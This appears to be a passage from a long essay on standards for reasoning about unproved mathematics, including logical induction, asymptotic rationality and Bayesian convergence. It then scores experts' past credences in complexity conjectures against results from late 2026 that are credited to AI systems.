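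A logical inductor could therefore spend its first million days certain that 7614829 is prime, certain that it is composite, and certain that 1 + 1 = 3. By the same theorem, a reasoner that copies a logical inductor for a million days and then gives every sentence a credence of 0.5 forever does not meet the criterion. No finite record of credences, good or bad, can show whether a reasoner is a logical inductor.

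Garrabrant and colleagues accept that their inductors break a version of Cromwell's rule, the statistician Dennis Lindley's advice to avoid credences of 0 and 1 except for logical truths and falsehoods. On some days an inductor may be completely certain of the false claim that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four. The theorems guarantee only that it will eventually correct the mistake.

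### Slack in the other standards

A program can be slowed by any fixed factor and still be asymptotically bounded optimal. Russell and Subramanian's definition requires a program to match its rivals only when it runs on a machine k times as fast, and k can be any fixed number. If a program that meets this definition is made to wait 10⁵⁰ steps before each useful one, it still meets the definition with a larger k, even though it is now as slow as the chess program they use to show what is wrong with calculative rationality. The definition also excludes environments whose complexity is below some number n₀, which may be greater than the complexity of anything the agent will ever face.

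The definition of an optimal polynomial-time estimator includes an allowance for error that vanishes as questions get larger. The allowance can be as large as you like for all questions of up to a million bits. A seven-digit license plate number has at most 24 bits, so the definition places no limit on an optimal estimator's estimates about it.

The definition also allows errors at large sizes, because it concerns average scores. Suppose all 2ᵏ strings of k bits are equally likely questions. Changing the credence on one of them changes the average Brier score by at most 1/2ᵏ, which is small enough for even the strictest version of the theory to allow. An optimal estimator could therefore be certain of the wrong answer to one question of every size. A logical inductor could not keep making such errors on a list of theorems that an efficient program can write out, because its credence in the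 nth theorem on day n must approach 1.

Both theories also compare a reasoner only with others that run in polynomial time, but running in polynomial time is a poor guide to whether a method can be run in practice. The table shows how many steps two methods take on an input of length n.

| n | n¹⁰⁰ | 1.001ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10²⁰⁰ | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 10³⁰⁰ | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 10⁴⁰⁰ | about 22,000 |
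| 100,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰ | about 2.6 × 10⁴³ |
| 2,000,000 | about 10⁶³⁰ | about 10⁸⁶⁸ |

The first method counts as efficient and the second does not, because an exponential eventually outgrows any polynomial. Yet the second method is faster for every n from 2 to about 1.4 million, by which point both take more than 10⁶⁰⁰ steps. The criterion still requires a logical inductor to withstand traders that use the first method, but lets it lose without limit to traders that need the second.

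### When a limit does constrain a present belief

Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, argues that a requirement on later credences can rule out present ones. In Lin's example, a scientist wants to know whether all ravens are black, and assumes that if there are ravens of another colour, at least one would eventually turn up. Lin requires that if all ravens are black, the scientist's credence in this would approach 1 as the number of black ravens observed grew. The scientist need not live forever to meet this requirement, since it concerns what the credence would be after any given number of observations.

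Someone who starts with a credence of 0 that all ravens are black violates the requirement, because conditionalization never raises a credence of 0. Suppose instead that the scientist starts with a credence of 1%, and with a credence of 0.99/2ⁿ that the first raven of another colour will be the nth. After n black ravens, the credence that they are all black is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/2ⁿ),

which is 56% after seven ravens and 91% after ten. The requirement therefore condemns one present belief and permits another. But it permits a great deal. A starting credence of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ would also pass, although the scientist would then need more than 330 black ravens to reach 50%.

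Lin's argument works because conditionalization makes each credence depend on earlier ones. A logical inductor's credences don't have to depend on the previous day's in this way, so it can give a sentence a credence of 0 one day and recover the next. Someone who learned logic by Pettigrew's rule, which removes impossible worlds and rescales the weights of the rest, could not recover, because a world with a weight of 0 would stay at 0. A long-run requirement is therefore more demanding for reasoners who must derive each day's credences from the previous day's.

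### Which standards say how fast

Lin also discusses the objection, based on a remark by John Maynard Keynes, that convergence is irrelevant because in the long run we are all dead. Statisticians can answer that they usually know how fast the error shrinks. By the law of large numbers, the share of "yes" answers in a random sample approaches the share in the population as the sample grows. Pollsters can also rely today on an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. It implies that with 1,000 independent answers, the chance of being wrong by 5 percentage points or more is below 1.4%, whatever the true share is.

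Russell and Subramanian give figures of this kind for their simple machines. Their universal program needs a machine only four times as fast, a definite requirement that a designer can decide to meet. Their general definition includes no such figure.

Kosoy and Appel give a rate of convergence, but only up to a constant factor. In one version of their theory, the estimator receives a second number, K, and gets more time as K grows. Its average squared error (Brier score) may exceed a rival's by at most M/(K + 1), so doubling K roughly halves the bound. But M can be different for each rival, and the definition doesn't limit its size. If M is a billion, the condition rules nothing out until K reaches a billion, because one average Brier score can never exceed another by more than 1.

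Logical induction guarantees the least about a belief held now. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a reasoner learns a pattern "in a timely manner" if, from some day N onward, its credence in the nth sentence is nearly right by day n. After day N, the reasoner can learn quickly. If an efficient program lists theorems, the reasoner also learns to believe the n²th of them by day n. But N can be any number. The algorithm limits each trader's profits, which limits how many times it can underprice a theorem in a way that this trader exploits, but not how late the last of these mistakes can come.

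They also prove that no program can give a general rate. Suppose one could. For any theorem and any margin, it would name a deadline after which the reasoner's credence in the theorem stays within that margin of 1. To find out whether some sentence is a theorem, you could then run two searches side by side:

1. Look for a proof of the sentence.
2. Look for a missed deadline, such as a day when the credence is 0.99 or less although the deadline for exceeding 0.99 has passed. Do the same for 0.999, 0.9999 and so on.

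If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If it is not a theorem, the credence approaches a limit below 1, because a logical inductor's credence approaches 1 only for sentences the axioms prove. The credence must then miss some deadline, and the second search succeeds. Running both searches would therefore settle whether any given sentence is a theorem, which no program can do.

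When a logical inductor gives a conjecture a credence of 0.6, there is therefore no general method for telling how close this is to the credence's final value. Mercier and colleagues make the same complaint about coherent credences that a program can compute only in the limit. The proof does not rule out convergence rates for a narrower class of sentences, such as claims that particular numbers are prime. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest studying the tradeoff between an inductor's running time and its speed of convergence.

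### Bayesians with computable credences

More is known about reasoners who learn from observation. A theorem of the mathematician Paul Lévy implies that an agent that conditionalizes on more and more data will, with probability 1, converge to the true value of the quantity it is estimating, provided that the data eventually determine that value. This probability is the agent's own, so the agent must be certain that it will eventually succeed. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2022, first published in 2013), the philosopher Gordon Belot argues that such theorems count against Bayesianism as an account of rationality, because they show that it requires a kind of arrogance.

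Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, ask where convergence fails if the agent's probabilities are computable. Suppose an agent thinks a coin is fair and estimates how many heads will come up before the first tail. Its estimate starts at 1 and rises to 3 after two heads. A tail on the third toss fixes it at 2, the correct number. The estimate keeps climbing forever only if the coin always lands heads, and that sequence has an obvious pattern.

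Huttegger and colleagues show that this is typical. They consider a broad class of quantities that a program can approximate from below and whose average the agent can compute. The agent's estimates of all these quantities converge to the truth exactly when the data are Schnorr random, which means, roughly, that no computable test of a certain kind marks the data as atypical by the agent's own probabilities. *Schnorr randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) gives a related result, under certain conditions, for learning an unknown parameter. *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) uses the 2024 theorems to answer sceptics about convergence. Failures occur only on data that are not Schnorr random, rather than on an arbitrary set that the agent happens to ignore. But typicality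 is defined by the agent's own probabilities, so an agent that is wrong about the coin may also be wrong about which data are typical.

Huttegger and colleagues' results on the speed of convergence are mixed. A computable rate exists for random sequences where every function computable from the sequence eventually stays below some computable function. But a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 0, and when they wrote, they did not know whether the other random sequences also have computable rates. For a wider class of quantities, they construct a case where, on every sequence on which all the estimates converge, at least one has no computable rate of convergence. This happens because the proof builds the halting problem into the quantity. Where a computable rate does exist, the theorem does not identify the program that computes it.

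These agents have limited computing power, but not the deductive limits of someone thinking about a conjecture. Their credences are about data such as coin tosses and obey the probability axioms exactly, which no program can achieve for all the sentences of arithmetic. The favorable results about rates therefore do not apply to credences in mathematics.

### One conjecture in many classes

Knowing the rate would still not solve the problem of the single case. Calibration measures how many statements in a group are true, so using it to judge one credence requires choosing a group. Grouping statements by the credence they receive is not enough. Suppose someone gives 80% to 100 statements, and only 70 are true. If they also give 80% to 50 statements they know to be true, 120 of the 150 are true, and they are perfectly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues mention this way of cheating as a reason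 to require more than calibration.

A single sentence belongs to many sequences. For example, "program p outputs 17 on input 32" belongs to the sequence "p outputs 17 on input n". Suppose 30% of the sentences in that sequence are true, and there is no efficient way to predict which. The same sentence also belongs to the sequence "p outputs n on input 32", in which at most one sentence is true. The first sequence suggests a credence of 30% and the second a credence near 0. A logical inductor must assign accurate credences along both sequences in the long run, but the sequences share only this one sentence, so any credence in it is compatible with the theorems about both.

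The standards differ in who chooses the group of sentences, and under a betting standard nobody has to. The reasoner must avoid lasting bias on every group that an efficient trader can pick out, to the extent that the frequency of truths in that group converges. If two groups share infinitely many sentences, a trader may be able to bet on the overlap, in which case the reasoner must avoid lasting bias there too. The theorems do not resolve conflicts between groups when the overlap is finite, which includes any conflict over a single conjecture.

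Under an average-case standard such as Kosoy and Appel's, the designer chooses a distribution of questions. For a reasoner that can divide only by 2, 3 and 5, the right credence that 7614829 is prime is about 24% if the number comes from a list of all seven-digit numbers, but about 50% if it comes from an examiner who flips a coin to choose between a prime and a product of two primes above 100. Estimates must also be good on any sizeable group within the distribution that an efficient test can recognize. The standard does not determine which distribution "there are no odd perfect numbers" comes from. Kosoy and Appel add that even a proof might not settle a bet on such a claim, because accepting the proof requires certainty that the theory behind it is consistent, and arguably we know that only from experience.

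The choice of argument implicitly determines the group. The rough count of solutions puts Fermat's equation for cubes in the same group as Euler's equation with three fourth powers. Discovering that any solution for cubes would generate larger ones moves Fermat's equation into a smaller group. Mathematicians discuss particular conjectures in much the same way, but no theorem establishes how often the resulting estimates are right.

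### What a finite standard would have to specify

For license plates, we can state a guarantee that applies today. Suppose we test all of the roughly two million programs of up to 20 bits on 100,000 randomly chosen seven-digit numbers with known answers, allowing each program 1,000 steps per number. By Hoeffding's inequality, there is at least a 99% chance that every program's average Brier score on the test is within 0.01 of its true average. If so, the program that does best on the test has a true average within 0.02 of the best true average among all the programs. The test takes at most about 2 × 10¹⁴ steps, which an ordinary computer can run in a few days.

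This guarantee must specify the number of steps, the list of rival programs, the source of the questions, the margin of error and the chance that the guarantee fails. Asymptotic standards leave at least one of these unspecified. With the 800 practice questions that Kosoy and Appel's construction would use to compare two million programs, the same calculation gives a margin of 0.22 instead of 0.02. A margin that wide is useless here, since giving every seven-digit number a 6% chance of being prime already achieves a score of about 0.061.

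The guarantee is also still about an average over seven-digit numbers. To evaluate the walker's credence, a standard would have to specify which smaller groups the program must also get right. About 27,000 of the 100,000 test numbers are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which is enough to check an estimate of 24% to within about half a percentage point. The number 7614829 is probably not among them. Narrower groups are more relevant to the number on the plate but contain fewer test numbers, so the standard also has to specify how narrow the groups should be.

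An open conjecture is a harder case, because nobody can generate similar conjectures with known answers on demand. The nearest substitute is the record of conjectures that mathematicians have since proved or refuted.

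## How well confidence in unproved mathematics has matched later proofs

Settled conjectures can test only credences that people wrote down before anyone knew the answers. Lipton (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, says that people have often discussed bets on P versus NP but that data for other problems is scant. The best source is complexity theorist Ryan Williams's 2019 chapter, *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity*, which gives percentages for 14 open claims. Other people recorded opinions in polls and blog posts, mostly without numbers.

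### The results of late 2026

AI systems settled many of these questions within two months:

- On October 5, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published slightly faster methods for two textbook problems, 3SUM (finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero) and all-pairs shortest paths. An Anthropic model supplied the main idea. Conjectures about half a century old had said that no such improvement was possible.
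- On October 6, OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture. As Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, reports it, the conjecture says that even if 99% of a set of simple equations can hold together, it is NP-hard to find values that satisfy 1% of them.
- The same day, OpenAI proved L = BPL, which means that random choices add no power to programs with very little memory.
- OpenAI also showed how to multiply two n-digit numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps, which the mathematician David Harvey says most people had believed impossible.
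- On October 26, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and its strong form, and Anthropic published its own refutation.
- On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.
- Also in November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic produced a 17-million-line computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how evenly the primes are spread.

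P versus NP is still open. Fortnow (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, calls it the biggest problem left in mathematics.

### Scoring Williams's percentages

Seto's *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* reproduces Williams's table of 14 claims. The new results settle four of them, and all four are false. The first is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is about 3-SAT. The second is its strong version (SETH), which holds that as the conditions in such a problem get longer, no method does much better than trying all 2ⁿ assignments. The third is a further version (NSETH), which holds that even checking a proof that no assignment works can take nearly that long. The fourth, L ≠ RL, is the claim that random choices help some programs with very little memory.

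| Claim | Williams's credence | Brier score | Score for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 70% | 0.490 | 0.250 |
| SETH | 25% | 0.063 | 0.250 |
| NSETH | 15% | 0.023 | 0.250 |
| L ≠ RL | 5% | 0.003 | 0.250 |
| Average | | 0.144 | 0.250 |

Williams did clearly better than someone who always answered 50%. His average score was also close to 0.143, the score he should have expected if his percentages were exactly right.

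However, the first three rows are hardly independent, because NSETH implies SETH and SETH implies ETH, so one algorithm refuted all three. If we keep only ETH and L ≠ RL, the average is 0.246, almost the same as for assigning 50% to everything. If we keep SETH instead of ETH, it is 0.033. With so few independent results, whether Williams looks well informed or no better than chance depends on which rows we include.

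Williams gave 15% to NSETH, 25% to SETH, 70% to ETH and 80% to P ≠ NP. These percentages are coherent, since each claim implies the next and the numbers rise in that order. They imply a 30% chance that ETH is false, but only a 10% chance that ETH is false and P ≠ NP is true. If ETH were refuted, conditionalizing would therefore lower his credence in P ≠ NP from 80% to 0.10/0.30, or about 33%.

Few people in the field seem to have reacted like this. Fortnow reports that his strong belief in P ≠ NP has not wavered. That can be coherent for someone who started with different numbers. A person who gave 98% to P ≠ NP and 90% to ETH would now give P ≠ NP 0.08/0.10, or 80%. Williams wrote that the order of his estimates mattered more than their values. In an interview with Peterman in *MIT Complexity Theorist*, he recalled that his figure for P ≠ NP was originally something like 75%, and that he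 raised it after Aaronson objected. Starting from 75%, the same calculation gives 17% instead of 33%, so estimates this rough can be used to rank claims but not for much arithmetic.

### Opinions without numbers

William Gasarch, who shares a blog with Fortnow, had drafted a post about two years earlier saying he believed ETH and the conjectures about 3SUM and shortest paths. All three were disproved in October. He had also believed the Unique Games Conjecture, so he counts himself "1-for-4". He gave no percentages, but if he had been 90% sure of each, his average Brier score would be 0.61, and at 60% it would be 0.31. Any credence above 50%, applied equally to all four claims, would score worse than 50% on each.

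Gasarch also polled his colleagues about P versus NP. In 2002, 61 of 100 thought that P ≠ NP, and in 2012, 126 of 152 did. These figures count people, so they don't tell us how confident anyone was. Hemaspaandra, in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74*, introduces the second poll, which prints many of the replies. Some of them contain predictions that we can now check:

- Aaronson was about as sure that L = RL as that P ≠ NP, which he compared to his confidence that a giant robotic marmoset from Venus would not eat him the next day. He was right about L = RL.
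- David Barrington expected a proof of L = RL by 2020, so he was right about the answer and wrong about the date.
- Boaz Barak wrote that SAT "almost certainly requires exponential time to solve", and Daniel Apon predicted a proof of this. For 3-SAT, it is false.
- Paul Beame expected someone to find, within a decade, a fairly fast algorithm that beat the limits implied by the Unique Games Conjecture. Nobody did, and the conjecture is true.

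Predictions of when problems would be solved did badly. In 2002, 17 of the 100 respondents expected an answer to P versus NP before 2020. Lipton recalls that *New Scientist* in 2010 put the chance of a solution by 2024 at roughly 50%, based on the histories of only 18 solved conjectures. Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette later studied 144 conjectures and could not reject a model in which each open conjecture has a 1% chance of being solved every year, though they thought the data too limited for a meaningful conclusion. At that rate, 4,000 open problems would yield about 40 solutions a year. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results after trying a model on about 4,000 problems for around three hours each. The two sets of problems differ, but a rate estimated from human work was bound to be a poor guide once AI models also began working on open problems.

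### What failed attempts were worth

Gasarch's first reason for believing ETH and the other two refuted conjectures was that many people had looked for faster methods and found none. How much this supports a conjecture depends on how likely the searchers were to find a faster method if one existed. Suppose someone starts with 50% credence that no such method exists, and then 50 independent attempts fail. The credence should rise to 99.5% if each attempt had a 10% chance of finding an existing method, but only to 62% if each had a 1% chance.

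The attempts were not independent either. Before he had heard of the new algorithm, Williams told Peterman that the known methods for beating n² steps on 3SUM all sped up the same basic search. Fifty attempts based on one idea may provide little more evidence than one attempt. A problem's reputation can also reduce the number of attempts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once people call it hard.

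Gasarch had a better reason for believing that P ≠ NP. A fast method for any one of the thousands of NP-complete problems would give a fast method for all of them, so failures in many separate fields are evidence about the same question. He noted at the time that he had no comparable reason for believing ETH or the conjectures about 3SUM and shortest paths. The algorithm that refuted ETH is consistent with this distinction, since it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem or for many other problems in NP. Its discovery therefore weakens the case for P ≠ NP less than the calculation from Williams's percentages suggests.

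Disbelief in SETH turned out to be correct, but people held it on very different grounds. Williams reasoned by analogy that other NP-complete problems had methods much faster than exhaustive search, and he saw nothing special about SAT. He had repeatedly failed to refute SETH, but did not treat those failures as strong evidence that it was true. Seto also believed that SETH was false and won a grant to refute it, but admitted having no real grounds for the belief. If Williams and Seto had given the same probability that SETH was false, they would have received the same Brier score.

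### Checked instances and heuristic counts

The Riemann hypothesis had both kinds of support. By 2004, Xavier Gourdon had checked that the first 10¹³ relevant zeros of Riemann's function lie where the hypothesis predicts. *Watching Over the Zeroes* (2018) warns against relying on such checks, citing the Mertens conjecture as its example.

The Möbius function gives every positive whole number the value 1, −1 or 0, depending on its prime factors. Let M(n) be the sum of its first n values. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the size of M(n) grows more slowly than any power of n with an exponent greater than 1/2. In 1885 Thomas Stieltjes made the stronger conjecture that the size of M(n) never exceeds √n. This holds for every n up to 10¹⁴, and there are good reasons to think it holds up to at least 10²⁰. But in 1985 Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture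 by showing that M(n) exceeds 1.06√n for some n.

A heuristic count gives the right answer to both questions. About 61% of whole numbers have a Möbius value of 1 or −1. If these signs were independent, like coin tosses, M(n) would typically be about √(0.61n), or 0.78√n, in size. This supports the Riemann hypothesis, but it also implies that M(n) exceeds √n in size for about a fifth of all large n, so the Mertens conjecture should fail.

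But the same count is badly wrong for the numbers people had checked. It predicts a great many exceptions below 10¹⁴, and there are none. Someone who compared the count with the data in 1980 could reasonably have concluded that the signs were not random enough to trust the count. Most experts did expect a refutation by then, but they had evidence beyond the count.

Checking instances of a conjecture is more useful when it tests a particular reason for doubt. For most of his life, Alan Turing thought the Riemann hypothesis was false, and he suspected that exceptions would become fairly common beyond some point. Odlyzko and others therefore sampled zeros far beyond the range that anyone had checked completely, and found no exceptions. This counted against Turing's suspicion in a way that slightly extending the completely checked range would not have.

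Like Turing, John Littlewood and Paul Turán disbelieved the Riemann hypothesis, which Riemann had called "very probable". A 2018 theorem of Brad Rogers and Terence Tao gave a later ground for doubt. The hypothesis holds exactly when a certain constant is at most 0, and they proved that the constant cannot be below 0. The hypothesis could therefore be true only if the constant was exactly 0, with no margin. The hypothesis is true, so the constant is 0.

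### Neat answers and useful consequences

In October 2026 Gasarch discussed whether a "pretty" number is a sign that a result is the best possible. He gave three main examples. The first was a common version of the travelling salesman problem. From 1976, the best method guaranteed a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. In 2020 three researchers improved 1.5 by 1 part in about 10³⁶. The second was multiplying two n-digit numbers in about n log n steps, which also looked optimal but turned out not to be. The third was multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, for which OpenAI had just reduced the number of steps to about n^2.25. Gasarch said he would think 2.25 optimal if nobody improved it within 23 days. In late November, OpenAI proved that it is optimal for methods that use only the four operations of arithmetic.

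People also had a practical motive for accepting SETH. Williams told Peterman that it would have shown that many textbook algorithms were the best possible, which made for "a convenient worldview". The Institute for Advanced Study's *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems* notes that ETH, SETH and the Unique Games Conjecture all have many consequences whether they are true or false. Two of the three are false, and Aaronson says many experts had doubted the true one. Their many consequences made the conjectures worth studying but did not help predict which were true.

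### Which conjectures get an answer

The settled claims are not a random sample of the claims people believed. Aaronson estimates that OpenAI's model solved about 10% of the problems it tried, and notes that P ≠ NP was not among the results, "surely not for lack of trying". Williams gave seven claims in his table a probability of 80% or more, and all seven are still open.

This is partly because many of the claims say that no fast method exists. One fast algorithm is enough to refute such a claim, while a proof has to rule out all of them. Suppose someone gives 70% to each of 100 such claims, and 70 are true. If researchers refute 6 of the 30 false claims and prove 2 of the 70 true ones, only 2 of the 8 settled claims, or 25%, are true. The person would look badly overconfident despite being perfectly calibrated.

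The cases that people remember and publish are also not a random sample. Hemaspaandra lists beliefs that most theorists held until proofs overturned them, including the belief that interactive proofs could never cover everything computable with a polynomial amount of memory. The list is a good argument for spending some time trying to prove the opposite of what one believes. But it contains only mistakes, so we can't use it to estimate how often theorists' shared beliefs are wrong.

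Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, argues that researchers can be too sceptical about unproved claims, and the refutation of ETH does not show that he was wrong. Someone who assigns 95% probability to each of 20 claims should expect one to be false. We would need to know whether all the other claims that believers in ETH held as firmly were true, including those nobody has settled, to judge whether they were overconfident in general.
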